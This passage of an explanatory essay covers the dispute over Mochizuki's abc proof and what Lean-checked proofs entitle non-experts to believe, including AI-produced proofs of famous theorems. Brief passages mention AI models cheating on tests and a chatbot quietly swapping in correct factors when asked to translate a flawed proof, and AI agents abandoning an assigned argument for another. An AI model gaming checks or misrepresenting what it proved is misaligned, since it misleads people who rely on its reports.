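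Mochizuki himself describes this problem as a vicious circle. When he tells people that the logic of the difficult part is simple, they don't believe that so deep a result could follow from it. They ask for a clear summary before they spend years on the papers, and he answers that they can understand the logic properly only by studying the papers in detail. The people best placed to teach them already accept the theory. If a reader who remains unconvinced counts as someone who hasn't understood, then everyone who counts as understanding will agree whether or not the proof works, so their agreement isn't evidence that it does.

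Wiles, by contrast, admitted the gap that a referee's questions exposed in his first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993. He and Richard Taylor repaired it within about a year.

The critics also left part of their case unargued. Critics who point to an unjustified step must say where it is and why it seems not to follow, and they did. But Scholze went further. A reader's comment on Peter Woit's blog post *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* quotes him as writing in 2020 that "there is just no way that anything like what Mochizuki does can work". That broader claim needs an argument that covers the original theory as well as the simplified one. In *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025), Mochizuki complains that Scholze and Stix have never published their report in a journal and have refused his offers to discuss it further.

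Scholze and Stix had no duty to keep talking to Mochizuki forever. But according to Kedlaya, efforts to understand the theory stalled partly because many mathematicians believed that their 2018 report had found a basic contradiction in it. People who relied on the report deserved a fuller version. Kedlaya later spoke to experts, attended more meetings, and concluded that the apparent contradiction came from a miscommunication, but he considers the proof unresolved.

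### What a non-expert can see

Credentials don't favor either side. Mochizuki made his name in the 1990s by proving a conjecture of Alexander Grothendieck about anabelian geometry, so he is very different from the amateurs on Woeginger's list. His main critics are just as distinguished. Mochizuki says that another critic, evidently Joshi, who has written a series of preprints, has published no journal papers in the two most relevant fields and so isn't a professional in either. That may be a reason to read other work before the preprints, but it doesn't identify a mistake in them.

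Counting the experts on each side is more useful, though it requires care. Mochizuki says that quite a number of mathematicians understand the theory and that people have verified it countless times. But most of its prominent defenders learned it from him or work closely with him, so their agreement may add little to his own opinion. Many doubters aren't independent either, since they have never studied the theory and rely on Scholze and Stix. So hundreds of opinions on one side and a few dozen on the other could reflect little more than the judgments of three men. The best independent evidence against the proof is that many capable people had tried to understand it by themselves before 2018 and failed.

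Publication in a journal is usually strong evidence for a proof. In this case the editors were Mochizuki's colleagues, and referees outside his circle would have had the same difficulty following the proof as everyone else. The journal's decision is some evidence that the referees found no mistake, but weaker evidence than the same decision by a journal with no connection to him.

Track records don't help much, because both sides have proved important theorems that mathematicians accept. Scholze's record does offer some evidence of how he treats doubt. In December 2020, he asked experts in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to verify one of his difficult theorems. They finished in July 2022 and confirmed that it was correct.

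Anderson counts false accusations of dishonesty as a warning sign. In September 2025, James Douglas Boyd, who had interviewed Mochizuki at length, published an article defending part of the Scholze–Stix argument. Mochizuki wrote that he could hardly recall a comparable case of "overt fraud/duplicity/charlatanism" in his career. His evidence was that Boyd had seemed to agree with him in private, but people can change their minds without deceiving anyone. Mochizuki's anger doesn't affect whether Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11, but it makes it harder for others to say openly that they aren't convinced.

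An outsider can use these signs to estimate roughly how likely it is that Mochizuki's papers contain a working proof. Suppose she would give even odds to a proof of a famous conjecture by someone with his record. Suppose also that specialists would resist a correct proof this strongly and for this long one time in ten, and a faulty one nine times in ten. Their resistance then divides the odds by 9. If his institute's journal would accept 90 percent of such proofs when they are correct and 45 percent when they are wrong, its acceptance doubles the odds. The final odds are 2 to 9, a probability of about 18 percent.

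These figures are guesses, and the figure for resistance matters most. If mathematicians would resist a correct proof in such an unfamiliar style three times in ten, her credence should be 40 percent. If they would resist it only one time in thirty, her credence should be about 7 percent. So she has good reason to think the proof probably doesn't work, but not to be sure. She shouldn't treat the resistance and the 2018 report as separate evidence and divide the odds twice, because much of the resistance since 2018 is due to the report.

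### Checking the proof by computer

The proof-checking software Lean offers a way around the question of whom to trust, since it checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it. Two groups have been trying to put Mochizuki's theory into Lean.

One is his own, which includes his RIMS colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. In his October 2025 report, Mochizuki called this work an important goal, and in April 2026 he laid out five stages:

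1. Derive Corollary 3.12 from Theorem 3.11.
2. Prove Theorem 3.11, assuming the first two papers.
3. Prove the first two papers, assuming earlier work.
4. Prove the earlier work, done between 1995 and 2015.
5. Check the numerical estimates that lead to the abc conjecture.

The group was then early in the first stage. Mochizuki said its code was still a skeleton and not ready for release. He regards Lean mainly as a way of communicating, because he thinks the logic is simple and already correct. He hopes a precise record will stop people from misreading it.

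He also said that the code already records the logic of the final portion in a way that nobody can deny. But the code starts from a new intermediate statement, which Mochizuki calls "3.11.5" and which appears nowhere in the original papers. If the difficulty lies in getting from Theorem 3.11 to that statement, the code doesn't check this step. Similarly, a computer could confirm that 2 = 1 follows from line 5 of the napkin proof as long as *b* isn't zero, but the mistake is in how the proof reached line 5. Mochizuki reported substantial progress on the earlier part but hadn't finished it.

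The other group is the LANA project (short for "Lean for anabelian geometry") at ZEN University, an online university in Japan. It began work in earnest in September 2024 and kept its existence secret until March 31, 2026. Its leader, Fumiharu Kato, had written a popular book about Mochizuki's theory. The other core members are Kedlaya, Hoshi, Johan Commelin, and Adam Topaz. Commelin and Topaz led the team that verified Scholze's theorem. Commelin had said he would join a project like LANA only if people who knew the theory took part.

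The team spent more than a year studying the theory, with Hoshi as its teacher, at meetings in Japan, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States, but got stuck. Topaz said that they had repeatedly reached the same point from different directions and could not get past it, though they could now state it precisely enough for Lean. Hoshi said that many members felt there was an insurmountable wall between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12, and he blamed his own explanations. The team had not decided whether it had found a real gap or had failed to understand the argument.

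This is better evidence than the earlier resistance, because these people did the long study that Mochizuki asks for, guided by one of his closest colleagues. Two of the five core members had reason to hope the theory would succeed. They were not all repeating Scholze and Stix, since Kedlaya already thought the 2018 contradiction was a misunderstanding. But they knew where critics had found trouble and may have looked hardest there.

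Suppose such a team would still be stuck 30 percent of the time if the proof worked and 90 percent of the time if it didn't. The odds that it works then fall from 2:9 to 2:27, and the outsider's credence drops from 18 percent to about 7 percent. The final credence would be 18 percent with the more generous figures for resistance and a little over 2 percent with the harsher ones. Mochizuki's insistence that the logic is simple lowers these estimates further, because the simpler a correct argument is, the less likely this team would be to still not follow it after a year.

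Kato promised an interim report for July 17 on what the team did and didn't understand, and the team has since released it through ZEN Mathematics Center's *Project LANA* (2026). On December 8, Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) still described the dispute over Mochizuki's proof as unresolved. Public Lean code that gets from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 without adding a disputed assumption would outweigh every sign in the previous section, and code for the remaining stages would settle the matter.

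### Is the conjecture true?

Doubts about Mochizuki's proof should hardly affect an outsider's view of the conjecture itself, as with the failed proofs about P versus NP. Most number theorists already believed the conjecture for other reasons before the proof appeared in 2012. If the outsider would be 95 percent sure of it without the proof, and she gives the proof a 7 percent chance of being correct, she should be about 95.3 percent sure overall. Learning that the proof had failed would take her back to 95.

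The conjecture may now have a proof by another route. On December 7, 2026, according to Raw Story, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced proofs of the abc conjecture and many other well-known statements about numbers. He had worked on them with a colleague and relied heavily on Claude, the company's AI model. Less than three weeks earlier, he had released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean community certified the next day. This time he released only the statements of the results. Lausson (2026), in *« C'est énorme pour la théorie des nombres »*, counted 41 files on December 9, none with a proof. Where each proof belongs, the files have the word "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Alpöge said the proofs would be out soon.

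O'Neil's rule applies to Alpöge as much as to Mochizuki, so Alpöge hasn't yet given other mathematicians a proof. In his October 2025 report, Mochizuki quotes a European Mathematical Society code of practice, under which mathematicians should announce a theorem only when they believe they can supply full details in good time. Mochizuki released his details at once, but most specialists couldn't use them. Anyone with a computer will be able to check Alpöge's details when he releases them.

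In the meantime, outsiders can rely on his track record, which is short but directly relevant because his last announcement of this size was correct. He has also written the new statements in a form that will expose any failure quickly, which he would have little reason to do if he were bluffing. The mathematician Daniel Litt noted that there were no proofs yet but said he expected them shortly. An outsider can reasonably be more than 90 percent confident that the conjecture has been proved, but should lower that figure if months go by without the files.

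A proof by Alpöge would be little evidence that Mochizuki's is correct. If the outsider was already 95 percent sure of the conjecture, becoming certain of it would raise her confidence in Mochizuki's proof only from 6.9 percent to 7.2 percent. The LANA team would still have to derive Corollary 3.12 from Theorem 3.11, and fewer mathematicians would have a reason to help.

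## What does a computer-checked proof entitle a non-expert to believe?

Hardly anyone will be able to read Alpöge's proof of the abc conjecture once he releases it, but anyone with a large enough computer will be able to check it. A person who runs the check will see only that a program finished without reporting an error. What that entitles her to believe depends on which parts of the verification the program does and which it leaves to people.

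A formal proof spells out every step, down to the axioms of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, so that a machine can check all of it. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is now the most popular proof checker among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Its users share Mathlib, a library of nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions, and experts check what goes into it.

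A human reader can skim past the mistake in line 5 of the napkin proof that 2 = 1, but someone who typed the proof into Lean would get stuck there. Lean cancels *a* − *b* from both sides only if the user proves that *a* − *b* isn't zero, which is impossible when *a* equals *b*.

Most of Lean helps people write proofs, and mistakes in that part do little harm because a small part of the program, the kernel, rechecks every step. If the kernel works properly and accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the axioms. A reader therefore doesn't have to trust the author, but she does have to trust the kernel and trust that the formal statement means what people take it to mean. Unless she runs the check herself, she also has to trust whoever did. De Moura told the Simons Foundation, for *From Trust to Verification* (2026), that mathematicians like Lean mainly because it lets them work with people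 they have never met.

*Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of Lean's official manual, The Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead. It advises users to treat AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. It adds that Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that it is the statement they intended.

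Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, turned these warnings into four questions in his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). OpenAI had just released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of them with Lean code. Some people thought the code guaranteed that those papers were right. Others thought it showed very little, since Lean had recently had a serious bug and AI models sometimes cheat on tests. Buzzard thinks such code can be strong evidence once somebody has answered his questions.

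### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right, in which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is not equal to *cⁿ* for any natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it, because a statement can be written in Lean without being proved.

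That mistake would do little damage, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is worse. In January 2026, mathematicians on the Lean community's forum looked at a formal version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The version offered two possible answers. In the thread *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes* (2026), Tomas Skrivan noticed that the first required a finite number to equal infinity, and that anyone could disprove the second by letting the fluid occupy an empty region, where every equation holds trivially. Less than three hours later, Mirek Olšák had disproved both answers in a few lines of Lean.

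Anyone who can read a little Lean could find the mistake in Buzzard's Fermat example, but some statements are much longer. The company Axiom recently used Lean to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked all the most intricate ones. He says the strongest evidence by far that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

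A computer-checked proof is good evidence that the formal statement captures the intended theorem if mathematicians had already proved that theorem, but poor evidence if it was an open problem. Suppose that a long formal statement has an 80 percent chance of being correct, a 15 percent chance of containing a mistake that makes it false, and a 5 percent chance of containing a mistake that makes it trivial. A proof in Lean rules out the false versions, leaving the correct and trivial ones. If the theorem is an old one that a good team would almost certainly manage to prove, the chance of a mistake falls from 20 percent to about 6 percent. But if it is an open problem that the team had only a 1 percent chance of solving, the chance that they proved a correct statement was 0.8 percent, against 5 percent for a trivial one, so the statement they proved has an 86 percent chance of being trivial.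 People who know the subject therefore need to read the formal statement of an open problem carefully, preferably before anyone claims to have proved it.

The Lean code may also leave out the paper's main result. Of OpenAI's 290 theorems with Lean code, Buzzard counted about 38 (13 percent) whose code doesn't state that result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had said only that some Lean code accompanied each paper, which isn't enough to conclude that the main result was checked.

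### Does the code compile?

When Lean compiles a file, it checks the file and reports any errors, but people have announced proofs without compiling them first. Around the end of 2025, David Budden said he had a Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. He once had a connection to Google DeepMind, which was known to be working on the problem, and Buzzard says this gave the claim some credence at first. Buzzard dismissed the claim on the first day, when Budden posted code that didn't compile.

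Very large proofs are harder to compile. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in 13 million lines, after working largely on its own for 11 days. When the company asked Buzzard to look at it, his computer ran out of memory. He said he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He ran the code in isolation at first, because AI-written code could in theory delete a user's files.

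Code can compile and still have holes, such as a "sorry" or an axiom that the author added. A simple command lists every axiom a proof uses, and a finished proof should use only Lean's three standard ones. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, says that each additional axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. If that means halving the odds that the proof is sound, five extra axioms turn odds of 32 to 1 into even odds. In the discussion that followed, Niels Voss recalled that some proofs in a paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI system that writes Lean, turned out to be false. An old version of Lean had sometimes inserted "sorry" without warning, which the command for listing axioms would have shown.

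### Does it prove that statement?

Even if a reader recognizes the formal statement and the code compiles, the code may not prove what she thinks it does. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a page of advice for claimants, explains that Lean lets users replace its standard definitions, including those of whole numbers and addition. Someone could therefore prove a line that looks exactly like Fermat's Last Theorem but means something else. Someone could also easily name a complicated statement "TheRiemannHypothesis", whatever it means.

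The Lean developers wrote a program called Comparator so that nobody has to search millions of lines for tricks like these. Someone the reader trusts writes a short file that states the theorem without its proof. Comparator then checks that the long file proves exactly this statement from the standard axioms. In Anthropic's case, a comparator confirmed that Claude had proved Fermat's Last Theorem as Mathlib already stated it.

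### Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

The Collatz conjecture is that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, always leads to 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an incorrect disproof that he had produced with AI assistance. It had no missing steps, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an outside checker that Chris Bailey had written in a different programming language, accepted it.

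Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a plain falsehood and reported the problem, and the Lean team had a fix within an hour. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that two unrelated bugs were involved. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda checked that part but skipped a different check. Nanoda's bug had already been fixed, but Kumar's disproof had passed a version from about a week earlier.

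Two independent checkers would very rarely accept the same false proof by accident, but a person or an AI model looking for such a proof may still find one. The Collatz disproof relied on a mistake in each of two checkers. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developers had carried over that part of the kernel's design. Its agreement would therefore have added little evidence, like that of an expert who copies a colleague's answer.

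Paulson (2026), who helped to develop the rival proof checker Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Lean's kernel does too many complicated things that its designers could have built from simpler rules outside it. He says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a false proof that had got past a kernel, and he compares the second checker to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that fails when the first car breaks down. He is right that a simpler kernel has fewer places for bugs. But two days later, de Moura reported that an AI model specialized in security had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught every one.

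By October, the Lean team had added four checkers to Lean, along with a command that runs a proof through all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of the four, con-leche, comes with a mathematical proof that anything it accepts is consistent, provided that ordinary set theory is. Lean's own kernel checked that proof, but this is less circular than it sounds. A false theorem could get past con-leche in this way only if the kernel had accepted a bad proof of con-leche's reliability and con-leche also had a mistake that this particular theorem exploited. Con-leche could still go wrong if the software that runs it has a bug, so the team added con-ron, a translation of con-leche into another language.

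Breitner (2026), who created con-leche, says in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. A non-expert who hears of an astonishing result can wait a few days; the claimed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, for example, lasted three days.

### Does the written proof get the same guarantee?

People often publish a Lean proof alongside a paper, but the Lean proof can be correct even when the paper's written proof is wrong. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows how this can happen. Its simplest example is the theorem that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen asked a chatbot to translate a bad proof of this theorem into Lean. The bad proof factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, while the original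 expression equals 1. The chatbot used the right factors instead, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a correct Lean proof. Lean therefore confirmed that the theorem is true, but the written proof is still wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which proved that a fluid can develop a singularity when an outside force acts on it. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives (rates of change) than the result needs. The corresponding Lean code uses five, which proves a weaker result. For another bound, the code proves a different inequality from the paper's, by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct.

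They also prove that translating mathematical texts faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers all possible texts, including very ambiguous ones, so someone can still compare a particular lemma with its translation, as the three of them did. The mismatches matter to a mathematician who wants to use the lemma, but a non-expert who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore them.

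### What could an outsider believe about the Riemann hypothesis?

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The conjecture is that every complex number at which the function equals zero has real part 1/2, apart from some well-understood ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathlib's formal statement is equally short and also excludes the number 1, where the function isn't properly defined. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described that statement in a journal 16 months before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge.

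On November 20, 2026, Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, but no paper. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland began checking the code at MIT and logged his results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | What happened | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| November 20, morning | Alpöge posts the code. | Everything |
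| 16:43 | All 175,187 files compile at MIT without errors. | The statement, or a bug in the kernel |
| about 18:17 | Lean's kernel accepts every file a second time. | The same |
| 19:06 | Nanoda accepts the whole proof. | The statement, or a proof that fits bugs in both checkers |
| 21:19 | Con-leche accepts the proof and matches its theorems to Mathlib's statements. | A mistake in Mathlib's statement, or bugs in all the checkers |
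| November 21, 13:55 | The Lean and Mathlib communities certify the proof. | Almost nothing |

That morning, an outsider could reasonably have given the proof even odds of being correct. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. But Alpöge was a serious number theorist who had given strangers the means to refute him within a day. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Lean experts expected an answer within hours and didn't anticipate any obstacles.

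Suppose that one wrong proof in 20 would compile using only the standard axioms, because of a bug or a trick with the statement. By late afternoon, the outsider's odds should have risen to 20 to 1, or about 95 percent. If one in 50 of those wrong proofs would also pass two more checkers and the comparison, her odds by that evening should have been 1,000 to 1. The same evidence would have taken someone who started at 1 percent, roughly the record of past claims about P versus NP, to 91 percent.

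The certification, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answers Buzzard's four questions in order. It rests mostly on the tests already in the table, so the outsider shouldn't raise her odds as much as she would for entirely new evidence. It does add that dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported file, so the result no longer depended on Sutherland's computer or his word.

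Most outsiders still had to take these reports on trust, but many people could test the results for themselves. The fastest check took less than four minutes on a machine with 64 processor threads and about 50 gigabytes of memory. Nobody found a flaw, even though finding one would have made them famous.

An outsider could have misread a few details. Some of the checkers that came with a newer version of Lean gave no verdict because they couldn't handle one definition in the proof, but they didn't reject it. The slowest runs had not finished by November 22. Headlines mentioned the "generalized" Riemann hypothesis, but mathematicians use that name for several families of functions, and the proof covers only one of them, the Dirichlet L-functions.

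### A human proof on the same day

At 18:18 that day, while the kernel was finishing its second pass, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. Masullo had worked on it for 12 years without AI. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) explained that he had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish it. Brian Conrad, a Stanford number theorist, had been examining it closely for months, and Vakil wrote that "it is so far looking good".

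About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found in the draft with the help of AI models, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Chapter 13, which is supposed to reach the conclusion, was only a placeholder. Masullo himself said the draft was nowhere near ready to submit, according to 羅 (2026) in *12年手寫940頁 人類版黎曼證明遭挑錯*, a Taiwanese news report.

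Judged by credentials and endorsements, Masullo's draft had looked at least as good as Alpöge's code, because a respected expert had read the draft and nobody had read the code. But Vakil had called the draft a proposed proof. He said that it looked good so far and that he hoped people would check it and fill any small gaps. Frank Calegari, a number theorist who writes the blog Persiflage, thinks Vakil shouldn't have posted it, because readers would take the post as an endorsement by the society's president. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), he says that doubt is a healthy response to any such claim. He is right about the effect on outsiders, who are more likely to notice Vakil's position than his caveats.

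The hypothesis has another proof, so the problems in Masullo's draft are no reason to doubt it. They also don't show that Masullo's approach is worthless, and the mathematical physicist John Baez thinks it deserves study even if the proof fails. Baez also noticed that some AI agents assigned to fill the gaps in the draft switched partway through to Alpöge's proof. A Lean proof produced this way would confirm the theorem without showing whether Masullo's argument is correct, just as the chatbot's proof did not repair the bad factoring.

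### When do experts owe a claim their time?

No mathematician can read every claimed proof of a famous conjecture. A German prize for proving Fermat's Last Theorem drew 621 wrong attempts in its first year, 1908, according to Anthropic. The Lean community's advice page offers a cheaper way to decide which claims to look at. It asks claimants to:

- put their code in a properly organized project, so that other people can compile it with the same versions of everything
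- make sure that the project compiles without errors
- make sure that compiling it includes the file with the main theorem
- use only the three standard axioms
- prove the theorem they say they proved

If Mathlib doesn't contain a statement of the theorem, a Lean expert also has to confirm that the claimant's statement of it is correct. People on the forum apply a shorter version of this rule. When the discussion of Budden's claim turned to a bet about it, Buzzard said there was no Lean code, so there was no story.

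The rule is fairer than judging people by their credentials. Rute recalls two cases in which complete outsiders solved problems close to his field with unreadable proofs, and mathematicians were generous enough to work through them. An amateur whose code passes the first four tests doesn't depend on that generosity, because an expert has to read only the statement. Buzzard doubts that the advice will reach the people who most need it, because many will simply believe a chatbot that flatters them.

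The rule does not mean that a claim without code is probably false. Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had no code for 31 years, and formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres took about 20 work-years. Missing code is evidence in the same way as silence after an objection, and its weight depends on how many claimants with correct proofs would supply code. If only 5 percent would, its absence hardly matters. If half would, and nobody with a wrong proof could, its absence halves the odds that the proof is correct. AI is moving mathematics toward the second case. Anthropic's researchers needed only three personal AI subscriptions and three days to formalize a well-known theorem about sums of three primes.

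Code that passes every test gives people a reason to believe the theorem, but Sophie Huiberts, a researcher in optimization, argues in *This is normal bad work* (2026) that anyone who proves a theorem must also at least explain what they did and which ideas are new. She faults OpenAI's papers for not doing so. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* (2026), Calegari agrees that those papers are atrociously written, though he finds some of the ideas tremendous. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, a protest against an AI-assisted mathematics contest at Caltech, complains that AI companies leave mathematicians to verify, explain and sometimes discredit the companies' results without pay. Lean takes over most of the verifying, but it may delay the explaining, because, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) observes, mathematicians can now use Lean code as a time-stamp to claim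 a theorem before writing it up.

### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

Two days after the certification, nobody could explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis from beginning to end, and Alpöge said he hadn't mastered large parts of it. In Hardwig's physics paper example, no single author held all the evidence, but the 99 authors held it among them. Mathematicians did not understand the whole of Alpöge's proof even collectively, but they had excellent evidence that a correct argument exists.

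For many purposes this is enough. Thousands of published results begin by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption. A non-expert has lost nothing, since she would not have followed the proof anyway and believes most theorems on the same kind of evidence. Mathematicians have more reason to be dissatisfied. Calegari tells his students that understanding is the goal, and a proof that people understand lets them see which other problems its ideas might solve. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument enormously.

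Lean's check of a theorem does not cover other claims made about it. Alpöge's note said that a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and news reports repeated the figure. Three days later, he said that this had been a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). The theorem and the page count appeared in the same announcement, but Lean had checked only the theorem. It also hasn't checked any account of why the hypothesis holds or what it means for cryptography or physics. A non-expert should judge those claims as she would any other expert's word.
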